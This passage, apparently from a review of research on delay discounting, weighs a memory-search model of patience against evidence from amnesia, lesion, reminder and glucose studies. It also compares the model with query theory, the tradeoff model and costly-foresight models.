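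People use the prefrontal cortex for planning and for holding information in mind. If the model's search depends on this area, then damaging it, suppressing it or keeping it busy should make people discount more steeply. *Flexible coding schemes in dorsomedial prefrontal cortex underlie decision-making during delay discounting* uses this idea to interpret an experiment in which researchers suppressed part of rats' prefrontal cortex with light. The rats kept choosing the immediate option, perhaps because they could no longer find the delayed one in their search.

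Amnesia provides another test of the model. Many people with damage to the hippocampus struggle to imagine new events and to remember old ones. If valuing a distant reward requires an episodic search, these people should discount steeply. If the search can use general knowledge instead, such as knowing that a year is a long time and that money is useful, they may discount normally but should gain less from reminders, because they can't turn a few words into a vivid scene. The model doesn't specify which kind of search people use for an ordinary question about money, so normal discounting in amnesia would count only against the version that requires an episodic search.

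The prediction about dopamine comes from theories of how prefrontal cells maintain a pattern of activity. In some of these theories, dopamine stabilises such patterns through one type of receptor and destabilises them through another. A more stable pattern corresponds to a deeper basin, so a drug that stabilises the pattern for a delayed reward should make people more patient. But a drug is unlikely to affect only that pattern. If it also deepens the basins of distractors, searches will get stuck more often, and discounting could become steeper. A useful test would need to measure the drug's effect on distraction separately.

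### Why the curve need not be a hyperbola

In the simulations, discounting becomes slower with a deeper basin or a longer search and faster with more distractors, but Kurth-Nelson, Bickel and Redish did not fit either simulation to anyone's choices. So the model predicts the direction of these effects, but not how much a reminder should increase patience. It is also unclear whether one set of parameters could account for both reminders and memory load.

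It also doesn't explain why discounting is hyperbolic. The network's curve is roughly exponential, and some of the simulated curves start with a plateau, where a longer delay makes almost no difference. Hopfield's results suggest why a network might produce a plateau, since recall is nearly certain within a short distance of a memory and only starts to fail beyond that.

In the particle example, the shape of the discount curve depends on the length of the search. With 5,000 steps, discounting is close to exponential, because the reward loses about a third of its value for each extra unit of distance, whether it is two units away or ten. A hyperbola that keeps 45% of the reward's value at a distance of 2 keeps 14% at a distance of 10, compared with 1.5% for this search. With 20,000 steps, the curve looks more like a hyperbola, as the loss per unit falls from 29% between one and two units to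 about 17% between five and ten. But even in the longer search, far beyond the distance a particle usually covers, the chance of success falls by a larger fraction with each extra unit, while a hyperbola falls by a smaller one.

A plateau would also cause preference reversals in the opposite direction from those found in most same-day experiments. Suppose rewards keep their full value for ten days and then lose half of it every ten days. The chooser would take $100 in ten days over $60 now. If both rewards were delayed another twenty days, the $60 would be worth $30 and the $100 would be worth $25, so the chooser would take the $60. Some people may discount this way, since a minority of Peters and colleagues' participants had a curve with a similar shape, but it is not the typical pattern that the hyperbola describes.

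One way to repair the model would be to assume that the range of a person's search varies between occasions. If each search produces a roughly exponential curve, the average over many searches would have a falling discount rate, for the same reason that a mixture of exponential discounters does. The average curve could then look hyperbolic, but averaging would explain its shape, not the search.

### Amounts, losses and alternatives

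In the simulations, value is just the share of searches that succeed, regardless of the reward's size. To compare $60 with $100, we have to multiply each amount by its share. Both amounts then lose the same proportion of their value at the same delay, so the model produces no magnitude effect.

The search model could produce a magnitude effect with an extra assumption. For example, *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* (Gershman and Bhui, 2020) proposes that people put more effort into simulating larger rewards, which in the search model could mean searching longer for larger sums. If $1,000 prompted 20,000 search steps and $10 only 5,000, then at a distance of 5 the $1,000 would keep 28% of its value and the $10 would keep 15%. The assumption is reasonable, but it requires a person to notice how large the reward is before starting to search for it.

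To explain why people discount losses less than gains, the model must also assume that they find future losses more easily than future gains. Dread might make losses easier to find. The model correctly predicts that drawing attention to a later loss makes people less willing to postpone it, because a loss that is easier to find weighs more heavily.

Another difficulty is that the simulations value each reward separately. Kurth-Nelson describes a 2011 study by Bickel and colleagues in which people chose between money or cocaine now and money or cocaine later. Discounting depended on the combination of immediate and delayed goods (P = 0.039). If people valued each option separately, the immediate good shouldn't have affected how steeply they discounted the delayed one. The search model could account for this result by treating immediate cocaine as a deep basin close to the start, which would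 trap searches for the money. That seems a natural extension, and it would mean that a strong temptation makes people impatient partly by keeping them from thinking of other outcomes.

### How the two models fit together

The 2009 and 2012 models apply to different kinds of choice. In Kurth-Nelson and Redish's 2009 model, each micro-agent learns what a situation is worth from the rewards that follow it. This suits a pigeon or a rat that chooses between the same two levers hundreds of times, but not a person choosing between $24 today and $35 in 29 days, who has probably never met this choice before and so has no learned value for it.

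The search model deals with this kind of choice because the person works out a value when asked. But it contains no learning from reward. The modeller sets the position and depth of the basins, and nothing that happens after a choice changes them. The model therefore can't explain how a pigeon discovers that one key brings food after two seconds and another after ten. It also doesn't explain the straight lines in Mazur's pigeon data, which the learning model reproduces.

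Kurth-Nelson and Redish connect this division with a theory in which several systems control behaviour. Learning models like the 2009 one generally describe habits, which animals build up slowly and familiar situations trigger. They expect searching, and the way people represent future possibilities, to matter in deliberation, which means working through what each action would lead to. Reminders and rewording should therefore have the most effect on unfamiliar choices. Someone who has made the same choice many times may rely on a habit, and an imagined event would then do little to change it.

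The two models also explain impatience differently. In the learning model, impatience comes from the mix of micro-agents, and changing that mix would presumably take a drug, a diet or a lot of experience. In the search model, a person may be impatient because they are distracted or can't picture the later reward, and a few words on a screen could change that within seconds. Both models could be true of the same person. The mix of discount factors would set their long-term level of patience, and the search would raise or lower it from one question to the next.

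The models also differ on how people commit themselves in advance. The micro-agents can do this without foreseeing any temptation. If people instead deliberate about such commitments, Kurth-Nelson and Redish expect the decision to depend on working memory, because the person would have to search far enough ahead to find both the temptation and the larger reward beyond it.

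## Have the search model's predictions held up, and do other explanations do better?

Amnesia is one of the hardest tests of the search model. A patient known as K.C. lost his memories of specific events in his life after a motorcycle accident. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day, K.C. didn't know, and he described his state of mind as blank. If people value a later reward by searching for a scene in their future, K.C. should have cared very little about money he would receive in a year.

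In fact, K.C. discounted normally. In *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time* (Kwan, 2015), he and five other people with amnesia chose between a hypothetical sum now and $100 or $2,000 later. At least a month later, they chose again with an on-screen reminder of an event due at about the same time as the delayed money. The table shows how far each person was from the healthy participants' average, in standard deviations. A positive number means more patience, or a larger gain from the reminders.

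| Person | Patience about $100 | Patience about $2,000 | Gain from reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.C. | 0.02 | 0.34 | −1.76 |
| D.A. | 0.84 | 0.18 | −0.93 |
| D.G. | −0.31 | −0.55 | 0.66 |
| L.D. | −0.57 | 0.69 | −0.49 |
| B.L. | 0.00 | −0.08 | 1.20 |
| S.N. | −0.66 | −0.35 | −0.59 |

Kwan also asked the six how they had made the choices without reminders. D.A. drew on his former profession to estimate inflation and interest rates, and most of the others mentioned a gut feeling. K.C. supposed he would put the money in the bank. None of them reported spontaneously imagining an occasion for spending the money.

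These results count strongly against the version of the search model in which people must find a vivid personal scene. A search through general knowledge could still produce normal discounting, but so could a simple rule, such as refusing any offer below half the later amount.

### Reminders for people who can't picture the event

The model also predicts that reminders will help people with amnesia less than they help other people. In *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, the published account of the reminder experiment, Kwan, Craver and colleagues compared the six people with amnesia to 20 healthy people and concluded that amnesia doesn't prevent reminders from working.

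That conclusion is right for D.G. and B.L., who gained more than the average healthy person. But the other four gained less, and the mean for all six was about a third of a standard deviation below the healthy average. K.C. and D.A., who gained least, had the most widespread damage. An experiment with six people can show that reminders sometimes work in amnesia, but not that they work as well as they do in healthy people.

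Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015), in *The medial temporal lobes are critical for reward-based decision making*, also found that patients discounted normally in ordinary choices, but got a different result when participants first imagined spending the delayed money, for example $42 at a theatre in two months. Only the healthy participants then became more willing to wait. The patients also described the imagined events in less detail.

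The two teams' patients were broadly similar, so the difference may come from the reminders. Kwan's participants used calendars and diaries to choose real plans, such as a granddaughter's birthday party, and S.N.'s mother supplied some of his. A person can know that a party is due in a month without being able to picture it, but has no such knowledge to rely on for a made-up evening at the theatre. Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015), in *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus*, discuss this explanation but note that Kwan's team didn't record what people thought about when they saw the reminders. In their own experiment, healthy people who described the imagined event in more perceptual detail shifted further towards patience.

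The search model's prediction about amnesia is weaker than it first appears, because the model can fit either result, depending on whether known facts can deepen a basin or only vivid scenes can.

### Waiting in real time

Rats with hippocampal damage, unlike Kwan's patients, are unusually impatient. In Cheung and Cardinal's *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement* (2005), they preferred a small immediate reward to a large delayed one. They went back to the large reward when the researchers removed the delays, so they could still tell the two apart. When the delays returned, their preference for the large reward fell much further than the other rats' did. *Impulsive choice in hippocampal but not orbitofrontal cortex-lesioned rats* describes the same impatience in a maze where patterns rather than locations marked the two rewards, so the rats' poor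 sense of place can't fully explain it.

One possible reason for the difference is that the rats had to sit through every delay, while the patients answered questions about imaginary money. In *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting*, Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023) tested this with seven people with amnesia and 16 healthy people. Participants could look at a photograph immediately, with thick black lines covering part of it, or wait between 1 and 25 seconds to see all of it. Choosing the covered photograph didn't end the session sooner, because the computer paused every five trials to make up for the time saved.

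The patients again discounted hypothetical money normally, but with the photographs they kept choosing to wait even as the delays grew. The discount curve fell to half of the reward's value within the 25 seconds for 13 of the 16 healthy participants, compared with two of the seven patients. Both groups enjoyed the photographs about equally and liked them less when the lines covered more of them.

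The search model predicts the lesioned rats' impatience, but not these patients' willingness to wait. If the damage had cut their searches short, the uncovered photograph should have lost value faster with delay, but it lost value more slowly. Perhaps the patients couldn't use their memory of earlier waits to judge how tedious the next one would be. The sample was small, and three patients had to repeat a session after giving doubtful answers, although the original data led to the same conclusion. In 2020, Masuda and colleagues had also found that animals with impaired hippocampal function kept waiting as delays grew, so such impairment doesn't always make animals impatient either.

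### Rats that pause to look both ways

Rats at a fork in a maze sometimes stop and look back and forth before choosing, a behavior psychologists call vicarious trial and error. Johnson and Redish found that hippocampal cells represented the paths ahead during pauses like these.

In 2012, Andrew Papale, Redish and colleagues ran an adjusting-delay task in a maze, with a small reward on one side and a larger, delayed reward on the other. The delay changed after every lap instead of every block. The rats adjusted the delay to a level they liked, then alternated between the sides to keep it there. They looked back and forth most while adjusting, and less once they had settled into alternating. This suggests that the rats deliberated while they were still working out the choice, not simply whenever the two options were close in value.

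In 2015, David Bett and colleagues gave the same task to rats with hippocampal lesions. If the search needs the hippocampus, these rats should have settled on a shorter delay, but they settled on much the same delay as the other rats. They also looked back and forth more when adjusting it, took longer to investigate the rewards at the start of a session, and responded less to changes in the size of the large reward. Patt and colleagues interpret the study as evidence that the rats had difficulty learning which delay went with which reward, not that they were more impatient.

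Papale's results support the idea that rats search before choosing. Bett and colleagues' results suggest that either the search doesn't depend on the hippocampus or rats can set a preferred delay without searching.

The hippocampus seems to matter more when people can see one option but must imagine the other. In *A Critical Role for the Hippocampus in the Valuation of Imagined Outcomes*, people made choices about food, sport and culture in which they could see the immediate option but had to imagine the delayed one. Those with greater hippocampal activity were more willing to choose the imagined option. People with Alzheimer's disease, which shrinks the hippocampus, were unusually impulsive only when they had to imagine the delayed option. This is the best evidence for the search model from brain damage, but Alzheimer's disease affects much more than the hippocampus.

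### How easily futures come to mind

The search model also predicts that people who think of future events easily will discount less. Eivazi, Hatami and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of delay discounting in intertemporal decisions by future thinking*, gave people one minute each to list things likely to happen to them in the next week, in the next year and in five to ten years. They measured discounting with Kirby's 27 questions.

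People who listed more events discounted less. The correlation with the logarithm of k was −0.31 for all events and −0.39 for those five to ten years away. People who listed more distant events involving money also discounted less (−0.31), but the researchers didn't find the similar link they had expected with thoughts about achievement.

The researchers recruited 114 people, but the reported test statistics fit a sample of only about 44 for the listing task, so the correlations are quite uncertain. The regressions controlled for education and gender but not for participants' scores on an ordinary word-listing test. The strongest correlation was with events at least five years away, although no delay in Kirby's questions is longer than 186 days. If listing events measures how easily a person can search the future, events in the coming year should have correlated most strongly.

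*Factors affecting temporal discounting* (2019) reports a related pattern in older adults, some of whom had mild cognitive impairment. Discounting was associated with how well they retrieved memories and how many members of a category they could name, but not with a test of switching between tasks or with how many words beginning with a given letter they could produce. A search through memory would explain the first two associations, but the search model also leads us to expect some link with general mental control. It's hard to see why memory would matter so much in this group when people with severe amnesia discount normally. Perhaps something else that declines with age affects both memory and patience.

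### Remembering instead of imagining

Recalling a past event takes much the same mental effort as imagining a future one, but in the search model it shouldn't make future money easier to find. An earlier study by Lempert and other colleagues found that recalling pleasant memories made people more patient, by 0.4 standard deviations and by 0.29 in a replication.

Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, repeated that study with small changes. Students described pleasant memories, returned three days later and chose between NZ$10 now and larger sums later, sometimes after recalling a memory and sometimes after relaxing. The 58 students in the analysis discounted significantly less after recalling a memory when the researchers measured the area under the curve (p = 0.042), but not when they used k (p = 0.138).

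The researchers also tested the logarithm of k, and found no effect with one type of logarithm (p = 0.134) but a borderline effect with natural logarithms (p = 0.050). Changing the base of a logarithm multiplies every value by the same number, which can't alter the result of this kind of test, so the two calculations must have differed in some other way. The borderline result is therefore poor evidence that memories help.

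In the second experiment, 68 students recalled specific events, recalled general types of event, or counted in their heads. Specific memories reduced discounting compared with general ones, but only in students who recalled the general ones first. Discounting after either kind of memory did not differ clearly from discounting after counting.

The third experiment, with 87 students, compared four conditions: imagining future events, recalling past ones, thinking about what NZ$1,000 could buy, and choosing with no instructions. Only imagining the future made people more patient than they had been at the start, when they chose without instructions. Most people pictured full scenes both when remembering and when imagining, so picturing a vivid scene isn't enough by itself to make people more patient. Only 15% guessed that imagining the future would be the only condition to reduce discounting,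 so a wish to please the experimenters is an unlikely explanation.

Students were also somewhat more patient when they chose without instructions a second time, at the end. Compared with this later baseline, imagining the future had a weaker effect (p = 0.009), which was not significant at the 0.005 threshold that Duff and colleagues used to allow for multiple comparisons.

*Remembering versus imagining* (2016) reports an experiment with 81 adults in which imagining the future reduced discounting of future rewards, and remembering the past reduced discounting of past ones. The search model predicts this if thinking about a time makes rewards at that time easier to find. The result is harder to explain if, as Ciaramelli and colleagues suggested, any escape from the present makes people patient.

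Experiments in Kinley (2023), *Time in mind*, suggest that the effect is specific to particular dates too. A reminder appeared only with rewards 90 days away, and at that delay people's valuations departed from the rest of their discount curve. Kinley had set out to test the idea that imagining lets people feel the full value of a future reward, but key predictions of that idea failed. Kinley proposes instead that people can simulate enjoying a concrete reward, but that for more abstract goals an imagined event serves as a symbol that brings the goal to mind.

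### Blood sugar and other resources

In the search model, the length of a search represents mental resources, and some psychologists once thought blood sugar was one of them. In 2007, Matthew Gailliot, Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control uses up glucose and that a sugary drink restores it. In 2010, X. T. Wang and Robert Dvorak reported that people discounted money less after a sugary drink and more after a diet one.

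The glucose theory of self-control hasn't held up. Junhua Dang's 2016 meta-analysis found that exerting self-control doesn't lower blood glucose, that people with more glucose left don't control themselves better afterwards, and that drinking glucose doesn't restore self-control. In the same year, 23 laboratories tested more than 2,000 people to see whether one act of self-control weakens the next, which is the effect the theory was meant to explain. They found an effect close to zero (0.04 standard deviations).

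Low blood glucose may still make people more impatient. Jacob Orquin and Robert Kurzban combined 42 studies in 2016 and found this effect, but it was stronger for food than for money. If glucose fueled a general search, low glucose should affect choices about food and money about equally. It seems more likely that hungry people want food sooner. The glucose evidence therefore gives the search model little support, though the model doesn't depend on it.

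The search model also predicts that reminders help most when a person's searches are neither hopeless nor almost certain to succeed. The closest evidence comes from *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation*, a study of 12 people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. They discounted more steeply than 41 healthy people, as the model predicts, and damage to this area also makes it harder to imagine future events. Reminders nevertheless reduced their discounting, as they did in the healthy group. Testing the prediction about reminders would mean measuring how much they reduced each group's discounting at several delays, and ideally giving some healthy people a memory task at the same time.

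### The order of reasons

Query theory explains patience by the reasons that come to mind, especially their order. Weber and colleagues propose that a person deciding when to receive something considers the reasons to have it now and the reasons to wait one after the other. Recalling the first set makes it harder to recall the second, so the option considered first gathers more support.

In their first experiment, people listed their thoughts while deciding about a gift certificate. Those who had more impatient thoughts, and had them earlier, discounted more. These differences statistically accounted for the gap in discounting between people who could delay the certificate and people who could get it sooner.

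The second experiment is good evidence that people did not make up reasons to justify a choice they had already made, because the gap disappeared when they had to give their reasons in the opposite order. The third experiment used an indirect test of memory, and its results supported the idea that answering one question interferes with answering the other.

Query theory therefore explains the gap between delaying a reward and speeding it up without the extra assumptions the search model needs. It could also explain the effect of reminders, if being reminded of a friend's wedding in June brings reasons for waiting to mind first. But it has no discount curve of its own, so it doesn't predict how much less a reward should be worth in a year than in a month.

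### Trading money against time

The tradeoff model, which Marc Scholten and Daniel Read introduced in 2010, dispenses with present values, as the heuristic model ITCH does. People weigh the difference between the amounts against the difference between the delays. In its basic form, a person chooses the larger-later reward if

v(x_L) − v(x_S) > κ × [w(t_L) − w(t_S)]

Here x_L and x_S are the amounts and t_L and t_S are their delays. The function v(x) is how large the amount x seems, w(t) is how long the delay t seems, and κ is the weight on time. Both functions flatten as they rise. A common choice is v(x) = ln(1 + ax)/a and w(t) = ln(1 + bt)/b, where a and b set how quickly v and w flatten.

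Suppose a is 0.01, b is 0.1 and κ is 4, and the choice is between $60 now and $100 in ten days. The money difference is 22.3 and the weighted time difference is 27.7, so the person takes the $60. If both rewards are delayed by another twenty days, the weighted time difference falls to 11.5 and the person waits for the $100. If the original delays stay the same but both amounts are ten times as large, the money difference rises to 45.2 and the person also waits. The model produces same-day reversals and the magnitude effect with one set of parameters, while the search model needs an extra assumption to produce the magnitude effect.

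Losses are harder to explain. Nearly everyone wants gains early, but only about half of people prefer to put off a payment of a given size. *The Unified Tradeoff Model*, by Scholten, Walters and colleagues, addresses this by adding a time bias, a fixed reaction to having to wait at all. In their example, a fan learns that a concert is a year away. Dismay at having to wait is time bias, and dismay that the wait is a whole year is ordinary time preference.

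For a payment, the bias can go the other way. Suppose a person must pay $20 now or some amount later. Each month of delay is worth $1 to them, but having an unpaid bill bothers them as much as losing $3, however long they have it. They would pay at most $18 in a month or $29 in a year. So they would rather pay $20 now than in a month, but would rather pay it in a year than now. A hyperbola can't produce both preferences, whatever the sign of k.

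Scholten and colleagues confirmed the model's predictions about delay, interval, sign and magnitude in four studies of single payments or gains, one of them preregistered. In a fifth, they confirmed predictions linking people's preferences about the timing of one payment to their preferences about the length of a series. These qualitative tests checked whether preferences moved in the predicted direction, but did not fit the model to individual choices. The model also does not explain why people have a time bias.

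The researchers write that models of this type consistently describe choices better than discounting models. But in a reanalysis by Wulff and van den Bos, discounting models predicted individual choices better. The tradeoff model also does not explain why a reminder of a friend's wedding makes people more patient, unless the reminder makes the wait seem shorter or the money seem larger.

### When thinking ahead is costly

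Some theorists keep the idea that people must work to appreciate the future but let them choose how hard to work. In *Optimal Discounting* (2022), the economists Jawwad Noor and Norio Takeoka model a person who can give a later reward more weight, but only at a mental cost. In a simple version, the person chooses the share d of the reward's value u to take into account, so as to maximise

d × u − c × d³/3

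The cost c rises with the delay. The best choice is d = √(u/c), up to a maximum of 1, where u is the reward's undiscounted value and d is the fraction of that value it keeps. If c is 100, a reward worth 16 keeps 40% of its value and a reward worth 64 keeps 80%. Larger rewards are discounted less because they are worth more effort, which explains the magnitude effect.

*A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* (Houser, 2025) describes Gershman and Bhui's model of noisy foresight, which reaches a similar conclusion. The noise in a person's picture of a reward shrinks in proportion to its size, R, which makes the discount rate k = 1/(βR), where β measures sensitivity to reward. If β is 1, a delayed $10 has a k of 0.1 per day and keeps 25% of its value after 30 days, while $100 has a k of 0.01 and keeps 77%.

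Thaler's answers only partly fit this formula. When the later sum rose about sixfold, from $60 to $350, the implied k fell by a factor of 7.5. But when the sum rose another elevenfold, to $4,000, k barely changed. The size of the reward didn't affect discounting at all in the patients with frontal damage. One possible explanation is that they no longer put more effort into larger rewards.

### What people look at

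In a 2017 study, Reeck, Wall and Johnson tracked which amounts and delays people looked at, and in what order. Some people compared amounts with amounts and delays with delays, as the tradeoff model describes. Others looked at one option at a time, as they would if they were working out its present value. The first group was more patient.

Comparing also seems to cause patience, since people became more patient when the researchers randomly assigned them to conditions that encouraged it. Their patient choices were faster too. The cause therefore runs at least partly from looking to choosing, which the search model doesn't predict, since the same information was available to everyone and only the route through it changed. (The search that these researchers track is a search of the screen, not of possible futures.)

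The evidence also makes it unlikely that one model fits everyone. People who look at one option at a time could be searching for each reward in turn, while people who compare the options may never work out what either is worth. A study that averages the two groups could favour whichever model fits the larger group.

### Where search and query theory disagree

An experiment could distinguish the search model from query theory by showing people the same two reminders in different orders. A week beforehand, participants would describe a pleasant event planned for the day of the choice and another for about three months later. On the day, they would see reminders of both events for equal lengths of time, in random order, and then choose between $60 today and $100 in 90 days.

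In the search model, the order of the events shouldn't matter, because everyone sees the same two. Query theory predicts more patience when the later event comes first, because people then think of reasons for waiting before reasons for taking the money.

The researchers could also give half the participants an equally vivid event due in one month instead of three. The search model predicts that this reminder would help much less because it is for the wrong date. Query theory predicts little difference, as long as both events bring to mind equally many reasons for waiting.

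A defender of the search model could reply that people pay more attention to whichever event they see first, which would deepen that event's basin. So the experimenters should also test how well and how vividly participants remember both events. If participants remember them equally well but are still more patient when they see the later event first, the search model would need a way for one search to interfere with the next.
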